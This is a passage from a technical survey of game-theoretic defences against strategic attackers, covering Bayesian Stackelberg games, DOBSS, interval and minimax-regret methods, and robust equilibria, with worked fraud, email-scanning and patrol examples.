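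For a fixed G, this family has a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of classifiers is, by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score can label one point either way, but they can't flag the lower-scoring of two points and pass the higher. The set of all classifiers has a VC dimension equal to the number of vectors. A less flexible family usually needs less training data, and Roussillon and Loiseau conclude that strategic attackers make learning easier here because their behaviour is predictable.

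However, the defender also has to learn G, and with one type, letting G vary can raise the VC dimension to 2. More importantly, the simplicity comes from payoff functions she is assumed to know. She needs each type's gain and loss for v to compute π_G(v).

### The earlier model with one known attacker

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, had already let the defender use any classifier, but against a single attacker whose payoffs she knows. He receives a reward R(v) even if she catches him, and detection costs him a fixed amount c_d. In the later notation, U^u(v) = R(v) and U^d(v) = c_d − R(v). The two add up to c_d, so the formula becomes

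π_G(v) = max{0, (R(v) − G)/c_d}

This rises with R(v), so the defender can use thresholds on the reward itself, of which there are at most |V| + 1. The attacker uses only his more rewarding vectors. Among the vectors that the defender flags sometimes but not always, he uses each in proportion to how often legitimate users produce it.

The fixed cost and guaranteed reward restrict where this model applies. Dritsoula and colleagues think it suits fake news and malicious apps, which do some damage before anyone removes them, but not spam, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. They also warned that with two or more types of strategic attacker, they could no longer reduce the game to a payoff matrix. Roussillon and Loiseau solved both problems by letting the payoffs be any function of v and assigning each type its own limit.

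### Computing and training the detector

If V is small enough to list, the defender can find the limits and the detection probabilities together with a linear program:

minimise p_a Σᵢ p_i G_i + (1 − p_a) Σ_v C_fa(v) P₀(v) π_v

subject to G_i ≥ U_i^u(v) − π_v × (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)) for every i and v, and 0 ≤ π_v ≤ 1 for every v.

The published version omits the condition π_v ≥ 0. Without it, the program could assign negative detection probabilities to vectors that attackers don't want, which would wrongly reduce the total loss from false alarms.

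The program has a variable for every vector, so it becomes unmanageable as features are added. Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, ran into an intractably large linear program in an earlier model with randomised decisions, and approximated the decision rule to make it manageable. Roussillon and Loiseau could instead keep the exact form of π_G and estimate the cost of each G from a sample. With N labelled examples, of which nᵢ are attacks of type i, the defender minimises

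(1/N) × [Σᵢ nᵢ G_i + Σ C_fa(v) π_G(v)]

where the second sum runs over the legitimate examples. (The paper says to maximise this quantity, apparently because of a lost minus sign.) She doesn't need to know P₀, p_a or the prior, since the sample stands in for all three. The paper also gives an online version that updates G after each message.

This formula uses only the number of past attacks by each type of attacker. The appearance of those attacks doesn't matter, because the model assumes that attackers will adapt to the new detector anyway. The defender must, however, be able to tell which type carried out each attack. A bank that can recognise fraud but can't tell a spender from a tester doesn't have the counts nᵢ, and would have to supply the prior itself.

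The paper proves that the probability of missing the exact optimum eventually shrinks exponentially as N grows, but it doesn't give the rate, which can be arbitrarily slow. A weaker guarantee holds for the expected cost, where the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

In a simulated bank-fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, training on 5,000 examples gave nearly the optimal cost on average, but in most settings it found the exact optimum only about a fifth of the time. In random games with four attacker types and 19 yes-or-no features, training never found the exact optimum, but Roussillon and Loiseau report near-perfect costs from only 100 examples. The second result is weaker than it sounds because only 10% of the traffic in those games is malicious and the penalty for false alarms is high, so a detector that never flagged anything would also score above 90% on their measure.

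### The credit-card illustration

Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount A of each payment and assumed a single type of thief, who gains A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank stops it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. The formula then becomes

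π_G(A) = max{0, 1 − G/A}

The bank never flags a payment below G, and every payment above G gives the thief the same expected gain, G.

Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraud and saves it ℓ euros for each honest payment above G. At the best G these balance, so the share of honest payments above G equals p_a / ((1 − p_a)ℓ). That share is about 29% at ℓ = 0.006 and about 2.3% at ℓ = 0.074. In the paper's results, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time at ℓ = 0.006 and about 10% of the time at ℓ = 0.074, which correspond to a G of roughly €70 and €630. If ℓ is below about 0.0017, the bank flags every payment.

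An honest customer who spends €700 would therefore be stopped nine times out of ten at ℓ = 0.006, because stopping them costs the bank only €4.20 in the model. Roussillon and Loiseau present the example as an illustration, not a system ready for use. It doesn't test the Bayesian part of their theory, because with one type there is no prior over types. It also doesn't show how many real frauds the detector would catch, because they replaced each recorded fraud with an attack by their hypothetical thief.

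### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Roussillon and Loiseau describe the equilibrium strategy as robust because it gives the defender the best result she can guarantee whatever the attackers do. The claim is right about the attackers' actions. A listed type can't expect more than G_i, however he chooses his attack. This holds even if he doesn't know the defender's prior, which he had to know in the regression game. The defender also loses nothing by announcing her detection probabilities, as long as he can't see t before he acts. The same strategy is optimal whether she commits first or both sides move simultaneously, unlike in the regression game.

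The guarantee doesn't extend to errors in the prior. In the card example, the bank expects to pay €174 per attack, but if every thief is a spender, it pays €204. It could instead limit both types to €80 by flagging no small payments, 20% of medium ones and 80% of large ones. That would cost €184 whatever the mix of thieves, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case cost. Relying on the prior therefore saves the bank €10 if the prior is right, but can cost it an extra €20 if the prior is wrong.

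The bank's original strategy doesn't limit what an attacker who isn't on the list can gain. If a thief could turn a medium payment into €300, he would get the full amount every time, because that strategy never flags medium payments. The model can include attackers who follow a fixed script regardless of the detector. In the conference version, Roussillon and Loiseau do this by subtracting the benefit of catching them from the false-alarm cost, which works only if the benefit never exceeds that cost.

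### What depends on nearly opposite payoffs

These results rely on the game being almost zero-sum. The defender's payoff is the opposite of the attacker's except for the false-alarm penalty, which the attacker can't influence. An attacker who maximizes his own payoff therefore minimizes the defender's, so her equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case strategy and is easy to compute.

Some departures from this assumption are harmless. If a spender resells stolen goods at half price, all his gains are halved, but his ranking of the options and the bank's best strategy stay the same. A departure can matter if it changes his gains without changing his losses in proportion. Suppose a spender whose payment is stopped also risks arrest, which he counts as a €100 loss but which is worth nothing to the bank. Large payments now give him an expected gain of only €25, while medium ones still give him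 €100.

The bank's original strategy remains safe. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022), a paper on long-running targeted intrusions, proves that a defender who plays the zero-sum strategy based on her own losses limits her expected loss whatever the attacker's payoffs are. The bank still pays at most €174 per attack if its prior is right. But if thieves can see its strategy before they act, the bank can flag just over 60% of large payments instead of 75% and still keep spenders from making them, which saves almost €18 per attack in false alarms.

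Only a bank that can commit gets that saving. If both sides move simultaneously and spenders make only medium payments, the bank has no reason to flag large ones, and the deterrent disappears. The order of moves therefore matters when the payoffs are not nearly opposite.

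## Committing first against several possible attackers

A defender who commits first can benefit from an action she would never choose in a simultaneous game. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a game in which each player has two actions. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
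| Defender plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the attacker does, a gives the defender a higher payoff than b. If both move simultaneously, she plays a, he plays c, and she gets 2. If she commits to b, he prefers d and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between a and b, he still prefers d and she gets 3.5. He prefers d as long as she plays a less than two-thirds of the time, so she can get as close to 3.67 as she likes.

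### The Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender commits without knowing which type of attacker will respond. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions*, give a standard definition. The defender commits to a mixed strategy x, where xᵢ is the probability that she plays action i. Type θ has prior probability μ(θ). If she plays i and he plays j, she receives R_ij^θ and he receives C_ij^θ. He sees x but not the action she will draw from it, and chooses his best response

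j_θ(x) = argmax_j Σᵢ xᵢ C_ij^θ

She chooses x to maximise her expected payoff, given these responses:

Σ_θ μ(θ) Σᵢ xᵢ R_ij^θ, with j = j_θ(x)

An optimal x together with the types' responses is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose an email provider has a slow, thorough scanner that can check the attachments or the links in a message, but not both. Half of all attackers are malware senders and half are phishers, who try to steal passwords. Each puts his attack in an attachment or behind a link. If the scanner catches it, nobody gains or loses anything.

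| | Malware sender gains | Phisher gains | Provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attachment | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Missed link | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The provider has only one number to choose, the probability x of checking attachments. A malware sender expects 3(1 − x) from an attachment and x from a link, so he uses attachments until x reaches 0.75. A phisher switches to links at x = 0.25. This divides the provider's options into three intervals:

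| x | Malware sender uses | Phisher uses | Provider's expected loss | Change across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | attachments | attachments | 10(1 − x) | 10 to 7.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | attachments | links | 5 − 2x | 4.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | links | links | 6x | 4.5 to 6 |

The provider's loss changes smoothly within each interval and jumps at the borders. At x = 0.75, a malware sender expects 0.75 from either method, but she expects to lose 2.5 if he uses an attachment and 4.5 if he uses a link. In a zero-sum game there would be no jump, because a defender is indifferent whenever her attacker is. Here the best x is at this jump or just below it.

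### How many regions there are

When the defender has more than two actions, the intervals become regions in several dimensions. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls them best-response regions. Each attacker type's expected payoff from an attack is linear in x, so a flat boundary separates the defender strategies at which that type prefers one attack from those at which it prefers another. A region is the set of strategies on the same side of all the relevant boundaries. Within a region, every type's response is fixed and the defender's expected payoff is linear in x, so a linear program can find the defender's best strategy there.

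If each of K types has A possible attacks, there are A^K combinations of responses, or about 95 trillion for 20 types with five attacks each. But most of these may never occur. In the email example, no x makes malware senders use links while phishers use attachments, because x would have to be both at least 0.75 and at most 0.25. When the defender has only two actions, each type switches attacks at most A − 1 times as x goes from 0 to 1, so 20 types with five attacks each produce at most 81 regions.

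Personnat and colleagues prove that with a single attacker and L defender actions, the number of non-empty regions is at most proportional to K^L × A^(2L). For a fixed L, this bound grows only polynomially with K, the number of types. Growth is exponential again when the number of defender actions increases with the number of types. Suppose ten attackers each want a different target, and each gives up if the defender guards his target more than 5% of the time. The defender can deter any subset of them, so all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations occur.

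Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such game in time that grows polynomially with the game's size. The problem is easy against a single known type. For each attack, the defender uses a linear program to find the best x among those that make that attack the attacker's best response, then keeps the best result across all attacks.

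### DOBSS

One way to reuse the single-type method is to merge all the types into one attacker, as in Harsanyi's lottery. This attacker chooses a plan that specifies an attack for every type he might turn out to be. With 14 types and four possible attacks, he has 4^14 plans, or about 268 million, and the method must solve a linear program for each one.

Paruchuri and colleagues avoided this conversion with an algorithm called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It puts the whole game into one mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all formulas are linear. They build the program in four steps:

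1. For each type θ and attack j, a binary variable q_j^θ equals 1 if θ chooses j and 0 otherwise. For each type, these variables must sum to 1, so he chooses exactly one attack.
2. A variable a^θ stands for the highest payoff type θ can get against x. For every attack j, the program requires 0 ≤ a^θ − Σᵢ xᵢ C_ij^θ ≤ (1 − q_j^θ)M, where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality means that no attack can pay more than a^θ. If q_j^θ = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the chosen attack must pay exactly a^θ. For all other attacks, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect.
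3. The defender's expected payoff is Σ_θ μ(θ) Σᵢ Σⱼ R_ij^θ xᵢ q_j^θ. This is not linear, because it multiplies xᵢ by q_j^θ.
4. A new variable z_ij^θ replaces each product xᵢ q_j^θ. Additional linear constraints ensure that, for each type, z equals x for the chosen attack and zero for all others, and that x is the same for every type.

The types can stay separate because no type affects another's payoff. The merged attacker's payoff from a plan is the average of the types' payoffs, weighted by the prior. If one type could do better with a different attack, changing only that type's attack would improve the whole plan. The best plan therefore consists of each type's best response. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that the separate and merged versions have the same optimal value.

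With 14 types and four attacks, DOBSS needs only 56 binary variables. These can still be set in 4^14 ways, one for each plan, so the worst case remains exponential. But the linear programs that DOBSS solves are far smaller than those in the merged version, which each need a constraint for every plan. DOBSS also rarely has to try every combination, because it uses branch and bound, a search method that fixes a few binary variables at a time and calculates the best payoff still possible. If that is lower than a payoff it has already found, it skips the remaining combinations in that branch.

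Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a security robot patrols several houses and a robber chooses one to rob. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older method based on merged types took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within the 30-minute limit, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types within 400 seconds. With seven houses, DOBSS also reached the limit in almost every game with more than eight types. These times are from a Pentium 4 computer. Faster hardware would reduce them, but they would still grow exponentially. An airport security system later used DOBSS to plan its schedules.

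The same tests measured the benefit of committing. With two or three houses, the best simultaneous equilibrium gave the defender the same payoff as the best commitment. With four houses, its payoff was almost 8% lower on average.

### When an attacker is indifferent

In the email example, x = 0.75 gives a loss of 3.5 only if malware senders use attachments, although links would give them the same payoff. DOBSS assumes that they use attachments. Both attacks satisfy the condition in step 2, so the program can set either binary variable to 1, and it sets the one that is better for the defender.

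This is the strong Stackelberg convention, under which an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. The usual argument for it does not depend on the attacker's goodwill. If the provider checks attachments 74% of the time instead of 75%, malware senders strictly prefer attachments, and her loss is 3.52. By raising the rate closer to 75%, she can bring her loss as near to 3.5 as she likes.

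The opposite convention, in which an indifferent attacker does what is worst for the defender, can leave the game without a solution. The provider's loss would be 4.5 at x = 0.75, and any x below 0.75 could be improved by raising it slightly while keeping it below 0.75. *Applying the Bayesian Stackelberg Active Deception Game for Securing Infrastructure Networks* credits both conventions to Leitmann and notes that an equilibrium always exists under the strong convention but may not exist under this one.

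The argument can fail when there are several types, because a small change in x may lead two types to make the same choice when the defender wants them to choose differently. Suppose there are no phishers, and half of the malware senders carry a program so destructive that a missed attachment costs the provider 30 instead of 10. The senders' gains are unchanged, so all of them are indifferent between attachments and links at x = 0.75. The provider wants the ordinary senders to use attachments and the destructive ones to use links. If both did so, she would lose 3.5, and DOBSS would report this as the optimum, but no x gets her close to that. Just below 0.75 all the senders use attachments and she loses about 5, while just above it they all use links and she loses about 4.5.

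Even with one attacker type, a tiny shift is enough only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. A small error in her estimate can put her on the wrong side of the jump.

### Payoffs drawn from a continuous range

A short list of attacker types describes a defender's beliefs about payoffs only crudely. An expert may estimate, for example, that a target is worth about 7 to an attacker, give or take 1. *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011) represents such beliefs directly as continuous distributions. In its game, the defender has too few guards to cover every target. For any division of the guards' time, the paper calculates the probability that each target is the attacker's best choice.

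Suppose the email provider thinks a malware sender may value a missed attachment at anything from 2 to 4, with all values equally likely. The mean is still 3. If she plans for the mean, she sets x = 0.75 and expects to lose 3.5. But the half of malware senders who value attachments at less than 3 have already switched to links, so she actually loses 4.0. If she plans for the whole range, she checks attachments about 67% of the time and loses 3.67. Her loss no longer jumps at x = 0.75, because a small change in x makes only a few malware senders switch. It still jumps at x = 0.25, where all the phishers switch at once.

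Kiekintveld and colleagues couldn't solve the continuous game exactly, so they sampled attacker types at random from the distributions. One of their methods gives a few sampled types equal probability and solves the resulting finite game exactly with a program based on DOBSS. The solution approaches the continuous game's equilibrium as the number of types increases, but the solver could handle only seven types.

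Another method, Greedy Monte Carlo, uses up to 10,000 sampled attacker types but does not optimise exactly. It starts with no guards assigned and repeatedly adds a little coverage to the target where it raises the defender's expected payoff most. It tracks each sampled attacker's best and second-best targets to quickly compute how much extra coverage would make him switch.

The researchers compared these methods on random games with five targets and one guard. Planning for mean payoffs did very badly, often worse than guarding every target equally. The exact solution for at most seven types did somewhat better. All the approximate methods that took more account of the uncertainty did better still, and Greedy Monte Carlo found the best strategy in over 90% of games, though usually by a tiny margin. In these games, optimising roughly over thousands of types worked better than optimising exactly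 over seven. The researchers tested every strategy against attackers drawn from the distributions the defender had assumed, so the results don't show how the strategies perform if those distributions are wrong.

### When the action is a weight vector

DOBSS needs a finite list of actions for each player and a payoff that is linear in x. But a filter's weights and a spammer's edits can each take infinitely many values. As the weights change, the spammer adjusts his edits gradually instead of switching from one attack to another, so an algorithm can't divide the weights into regions where his response is fixed and search them one by one.

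Brückner and Scheffer treat the commitment problem as a bilevel program, in which the learner's optimisation contains the sender's as a constraint. Such programs are NP-hard even if all their objectives and constraints are linear. They replace the sender's problem with the condition that no small edit would improve his objective, which adds one unknown per message. This works if the sender's loss is smooth and convex and he can change a message's features without restriction. His best edit is then unique, so their pessimistic assumption about ties gives the same answer as the strong convention.

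Their game has a single sender, but with K types the same approach would need K unknowns per message, which is far more manageable than A^K combinations. Equation 9 of Guo and colleagues, from the regression game, is a version of this problem with an exact formula for the sender's response.

The remaining difficulty is that the learner's cost can have several local minima, and Brückner and Scheffer's method guarantees at most that it will find one of them, not that it will find the lowest. This can happen even with a single message. In the earlier one-message regression game without the ridge penalty, if 10% of senders never edit and 90% are extremely determined (c = 100), the learner's expected cost has one minimum of 0.891 at w ≈ 0.13 and a lower one of 0.881 at w ≈ 0.89. A search that starts at w = 0 and only moves downhill will stop at the higher minimum.

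Another approach turns the classifier problem back into a game with finite lists. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) describes a nested game that Zhou and Kantarcioglu published in 2016. Its attackers differ in how heavily they alter data, and in whether they alter only malicious examples or legitimate ones too. At the lower level, the learner plays a separate Stackelberg game against each type to get a classifier designed for that type. At the upper level, she plays a Bayesian Stackelberg game in which these classifiers are her actions, and she commits to a probability of using each one. Quadri later applied the nested method to neural networks that classify images.

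Zhou and colleagues argue that a single model can hardly defend against every type of attacker. Some malware authors disguise a program's data, for example, while others scramble the order of its steps. But a learner who chooses only among specialised classifiers misses the compromises between them. In the original one-message game, with the ridge penalty and equal chances of c = 0 and c = 4, the best weight against the first type is 0.91 and the best against the second is about 0.45. If the learner can use only these two, her lowest expected cost is 0.398, which she gets by always using 0.91. Choosing between them at random raises it. A weight of 0.76 is not the best against either type, but it has a lower expected cost of 0.383.

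As with the bank's random draw, randomising protects the learner only if the attacker can't tell which classifier she has drawn. A robber who has watched a patrol for weeks may know how often it visits each house without knowing tonight's route. But if an email provider draws one filter and keeps it for a month, a spammer can use test messages to learn how that filter behaves, and the probabilities of drawing the others no longer matter to him. To keep him uncertain, the provider would have to draw a filter again for every message, and even then he could resend a blocked message until a more lenient filter let it through.

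## Guarding against every payoff in a set

DOBSS and the other methods that use a prior require the defender to put a probability on every attacker type. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) point out in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* that in counter-terrorism this can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs themselves. An expert may believe that a target is worth between 4 and 6 to an attacker without knowing which values in that range are more likely, but the defender can still plan using only the range.

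### An equilibrium without probabilities

In *Robust Game Theory* (2006), Aghassi and Bertsimas replaced Harsanyi's common prior with an uncertainty set of possible payoffs that both players know. Each player takes the other's strategy as given and chooses a strategy that maximizes the lowest expected payoff over the set. When both do this, their strategies form a robust-optimization equilibrium. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium if the uncertainty set is bounded. The ex post equilibrium also needs no prior, but many games have none because it requires strategies that remain best responses whatever the true payoffs are.

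The players need to agree on less than in Harsanyi's lottery, but the theory makes a stronger assumption about their attitude to risk, namely that they act as if the worst possibility were true.

In the one-message regression game, the attacker's private weight c is again 0 or 4, but the learner now has no prior. Near the equilibrium, her cost is always higher against the type with c = 4, so she plays as if she were certain of facing that type and sets w ≈ 1.21. Her cost against it is then about 0.82, compared with 0.73 at the Bayesian equilibrium, where w ≈ 0.97.

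Her highest cost is therefore greater in the robust equilibrium than in the Bayesian one. As in the Bayesian game, she raises her weight to make up for edits that she takes as given. If she can commit first, the worst-case rule gives w ≈ 0.45, and her highest cost falls to 0.58. A robust equilibrium protects a player against unknown payoffs only when the opponent's strategy is held fixed.

*Robust games* (2017) extends the model to a broader class of payoff functions and connects it to ε-Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. For example, if a player's true payoff can be at most r below her estimate and she chooses the strategy with the best worst case, then according to her estimates she could gain at most r by switching to another.

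### Which targets might he attack?

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) applies the worst-case rule to a defender who commits first. She has too few guards to cover all her targets, so she chooses the probability xᵢ that a guard covers target i. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks one target. The defender knows her own payoffs, but only the lowest and highest values that a successful or failed attack on each target could have for the attacker.

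For a fixed defence, each target therefore has a lowest and a highest expected payoff for the attacker. Take three targets:

| Target | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's expected payoff if he attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 6 | −5 |
| B | 3 to 5 | −8 |
| C | 1 to 3.5 | −20 |

Whatever his true payoffs are, the attacker can get at least 4 by attacking A. This number, R, is the largest of the lowest payoffs. He will never attack C, which can't give him more than 3.5. He may attack B, because B could be worth 5 to him while A is worth only 4. In general, he may attack any target whose highest payoff is at least R. The defender's guarantee is her worst payoff over those targets, which is −8 here.

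If she planned with the midpoints of the intervals (5, 4 and 2.25), she would expect him to attack A, leaving her with a payoff of −5. Although the intervals are wide, they rule out the attack she fears most. If she ignored his payoffs altogether, she could guarantee only −20.

Better protection for A can make her guarantee worse. Suppose she moves guards to A, lowering its interval to 3–5. R then falls to 3, which makes C a possible target, and her guarantee drops to −20 unless she also changes the defence of C. If she instead guards A less, so that its interval rises to 5.1–7.1 and her payoff there falls to −6, he has no reason to attack B and her guarantee improves from −8 to −6.

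### Finding the best guarantee

The set of possible targets changes with the defence, so a single linear program can't find the best one. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich instead pick a payoff D and test whether the defender has enough guards to guarantee it:

1. Assume that one particular target sets the value of R. Give it the least coverage that guarantees the defender D if he attacks there, and calculate R.
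2. For every other target, find the least coverage that would guarantee D there, and the least coverage that would keep its highest payoff below R. Use the smaller of the two.
3. If a target's lowest payoff would still be above R, add coverage until it isn't, since otherwise the assumption in step 1 would be false.
4. Add up the coverage. If it exceeds the number of guards, go back to step 1 with a different target. If every target fails, D is out of reach.

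A binary search then narrows down the highest D that passes.

Step 2 explains where the savings come from. Suppose an attack on some target costs the defender 10 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. To guarantee −2 there, she must cover it 80% of the time. But if the attacker gains at most 5 from it when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded, and R is 4, just over 20% is enough to send him elsewhere. (The formulas printed in the paper contain a stray "1 −" and would give these two percentages the wrong way round.)

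With n targets and an error tolerance of ε, the running time grows as n² log(1/ε), so doubling the number of targets roughly quadruples it. The algorithm never lists attacker types, because only the ends of each interval matter. In the paper's tests, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer program needed for 300.

Gaining this speed can even justify discarding a prior. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich took games in which the attacker's payoffs followed known distributions and replaced each distribution with an interval around its mean. For uniform distributions, the resulting defences had a higher expected payoff than those from Greedy Monte Carlo, the sampling method described earlier. For normal distributions, their expected payoff was slightly lower. The intervals' results are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried eight widths in each setting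 and kept the best.

### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule considers how bad an outcome is, but not whether the defender could have avoided it. Regret measures the avoidable part. If the defender plays x and the attacker's payoffs turn out to be u, her regret is

V(x*, u) − V(x, u)

where V is her expected payoff after his best response and x* is the strategy she would have chosen had she known u. Minimax regret picks the x whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest.

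Suppose the email provider from the earlier example faces only malware senders. A missed link is worth 1 to them, and a missed attachment is worth some amount v between 2 and 4. A sender uses attachments as long as the provider checks them no more than v/(1 + v) of the time. If the provider knew v, she would check attachments exactly that often and lose 10/(1 + v).

Under the worst-case rule, she checks attachments two-thirds of the time. Even a sender with v = 2 still uses attachments at that rate, so she loses 3.33 whatever v is. If v is really 4, she could have checked 80% of the time and lost only 2, so her regret is 1.33. Minimax regret raises the checking rate to about 69%, which reduces her largest regret to 1.08. But senders with v below 2.25 then switch to links and she loses 4.15, so minimax regret doesn't suit a provider that must keep its loss to 4 or less.

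Nguyen and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule is often far too cautious. In their example, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker's payoffs lie in the same wide ranges for each target.

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The worst-case rule keeps the guard at target 1 all the time, where he improves the result by only 1. If the attacker chooses target 2 whether or not it is guarded, the defender gets −6 when she could have had 5, a regret of 11. Minimax regret spreads the guard's time over all three targets.

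The criticism is fair for that game, but the problem comes from the size of the uncertainty set. The attacker's ranges are so wide that every target is always a possible choice, so the defender has to protect the one with the lowest payoff. In the example with A, B and C, the intervals were narrow enough to exclude C. When Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich gradually widened the intervals in their simulations, the defender's payoff against an attacker with the original payoffs fell only slightly. An expert who gives a very wide range to be safe can make the worst-case rule look worse than it is.

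Regret has its own weakness in that it depends on the options the defender rejects, which may serve as benchmarks. If she learns that a defence she wasn't going to use is infeasible, her choice among the remaining ones can change.

### Computing regret and asking for better estimates

Regret is also much harder to compute, because the defender has to make infinitely many comparisons, checking her strategy against every alternative under every possible set of payoffs. MIRAGE, the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues propose, starts with a random sample of these comparisons and finds the strategy with the smallest regret over the sample. It then looks for payoffs that would make the defender regret that strategy most, adds them to the sample, and repeats. The first step gives a lower bound on the regret and the second is meant to give an upper bound. The algorithm stops when the two meet.

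With 50 targets, this took about ten minutes and 15 rounds. With 20 targets, nine rounds were enough to get within 5% of the best value. However, the second step uses a local search that can miss the worst payoffs, so the upper bound isn't certain. On average, the regret the local search found was at most 1% lower than the regret found by two slower general-purpose methods.

A defender who finds the remaining regret too high can question the expert again. Nguyen and colleagues use questions of the form "Is this payoff above 5?", where 5 is the midpoint of the current interval. Each query covers both the attacker's reward and penalty at one target, so it has four possible answers. Choosing the target is difficult because more precise payoffs are useless if they don't affect the defender's decision.

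The only unknown in the email example is v, and the obvious question is whether it is above 3. If the answer is yes, she can check attachments 75% of the time, and her largest regret falls from 1.08 to 0.50. If the answer is no, her largest regret falls to 0.77.

With several targets, the most effective method in the tests calculated how much a question about each target would reduce regret, averaged over the four possible answers. It was about 20 times slower than the other methods and impractical for 20 targets. A faster method assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs currently responsible for the regret. In games with 20 targets, this method reduced regret significantly faster than asking about random targets. None of these methods allows for an expert who answers incorrectly.

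### Sets of behaviour

All these attackers have uncertain payoffs but always choose their best response. A real attacker may misread the defence or settle for a target that is good enough. The defender can then guard against every nearly optimal response without needing to know why the attacker deviates.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) does this with an algorithm called COBRA. It assumes that, among the actions whose payoff to the attacker is within ε of his best, he will choose the one that is worst for the defender. It also allows for an attacker who has watched the defence only briefly and so leans towards believing that all the defender's actions are equally likely.

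The part about near-optimal choices is equivalent to an interval game in which every expected payoff has an interval of width ε centred on the defender's estimate. The attacker may then attack any target whose estimate plus ε/2 is at least the highest estimate minus ε/2, which means any target within ε of the best. The equivalence fails when the intervals have different widths, because a single ε can't represent them. Widths may differ, for example, when an expert knows one target's value precisely and another's only roughly.

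A defender who uses a fixed ε guards equally against all attacker mistakes up to that size and not at all against larger ones. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) introduced MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, which instead limits the defender's loss in proportion to the attacker's. For each unit of payoff he gives up by choosing a worse target, she may lose at most β more than she would have lost to his best response. The defender sets β. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, note that MATCH had outperformed the leading method based on a model of human choice.

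Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, worked out the general theory. Let u(x, j) be the attacker's expected payoff from action j when the defender plays x. His δ-optimal responses are all the actions j for which

u(x, j) > maxₖ u(x, k) − δ

In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender chooses x to maximise her lowest payoff over these responses.

If the malware sender's v is known to be 3 and he always responds optimally, the provider checks attachments 75% of the time and loses 2.5. If his response may be slightly worse than optimal, she can lose 4.5 with the same defence, because he may use a link. To rule out links, she has to make attachments better for him by at least δ. This limits her checking rate to (3 − δ)/4, and she loses 2.5 + 2.5δ. With δ = 0.2, she checks 70% of the time and loses 3. Once δ exceeds 0.5, she loses less if she stops steering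 him towards attachments and checks 62.5% of the time, which limits her loss to 3.75 whichever method he uses.

So her loss rises smoothly from 2.5, although her loss under any single defence can jump. Gan and colleagues prove that this holds for small δ in any game where, for each of the attacker's actions, some choice of x makes that action strictly best for him. This is a useful answer to the charge of over-caution, because allowing for small mistakes adds only a little to the defender's loss, and the added loss vanishes as δ approaches zero.

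The strict inequality in the definition matters. If the attacker could also choose an action exactly δ below his best, the provider would have to check less than 70% of the time and could get as close as she liked to a loss of 3 without reaching it. Gan and colleagues point out that the variant Pita and colleagues studied may have no equilibrium.

Computation is the main drawback. Finding a defence close to the δ-robust optimum in a general game is NP-hard, even with one known attacker. Gan and colleagues give an approximation algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The interval algorithm avoids this difficulty only because payoffs at each target in a security game depend solely on that target's coverage.

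*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extends the same caution to a leader facing several attackers who also play a game among themselves. That game may have many equilibria, and each attacker may do better in some than in others, so the leader can't assume, as under the strong Stackelberg convention, that they will choose the one she prefers. She instead plans for the one that is worst for her. Because the set of exact equilibria can change abruptly with her strategy, the paper has her consider approximate equilibria and studies what happens as the approximation error shrinks.

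### Classifiers that must work the first time

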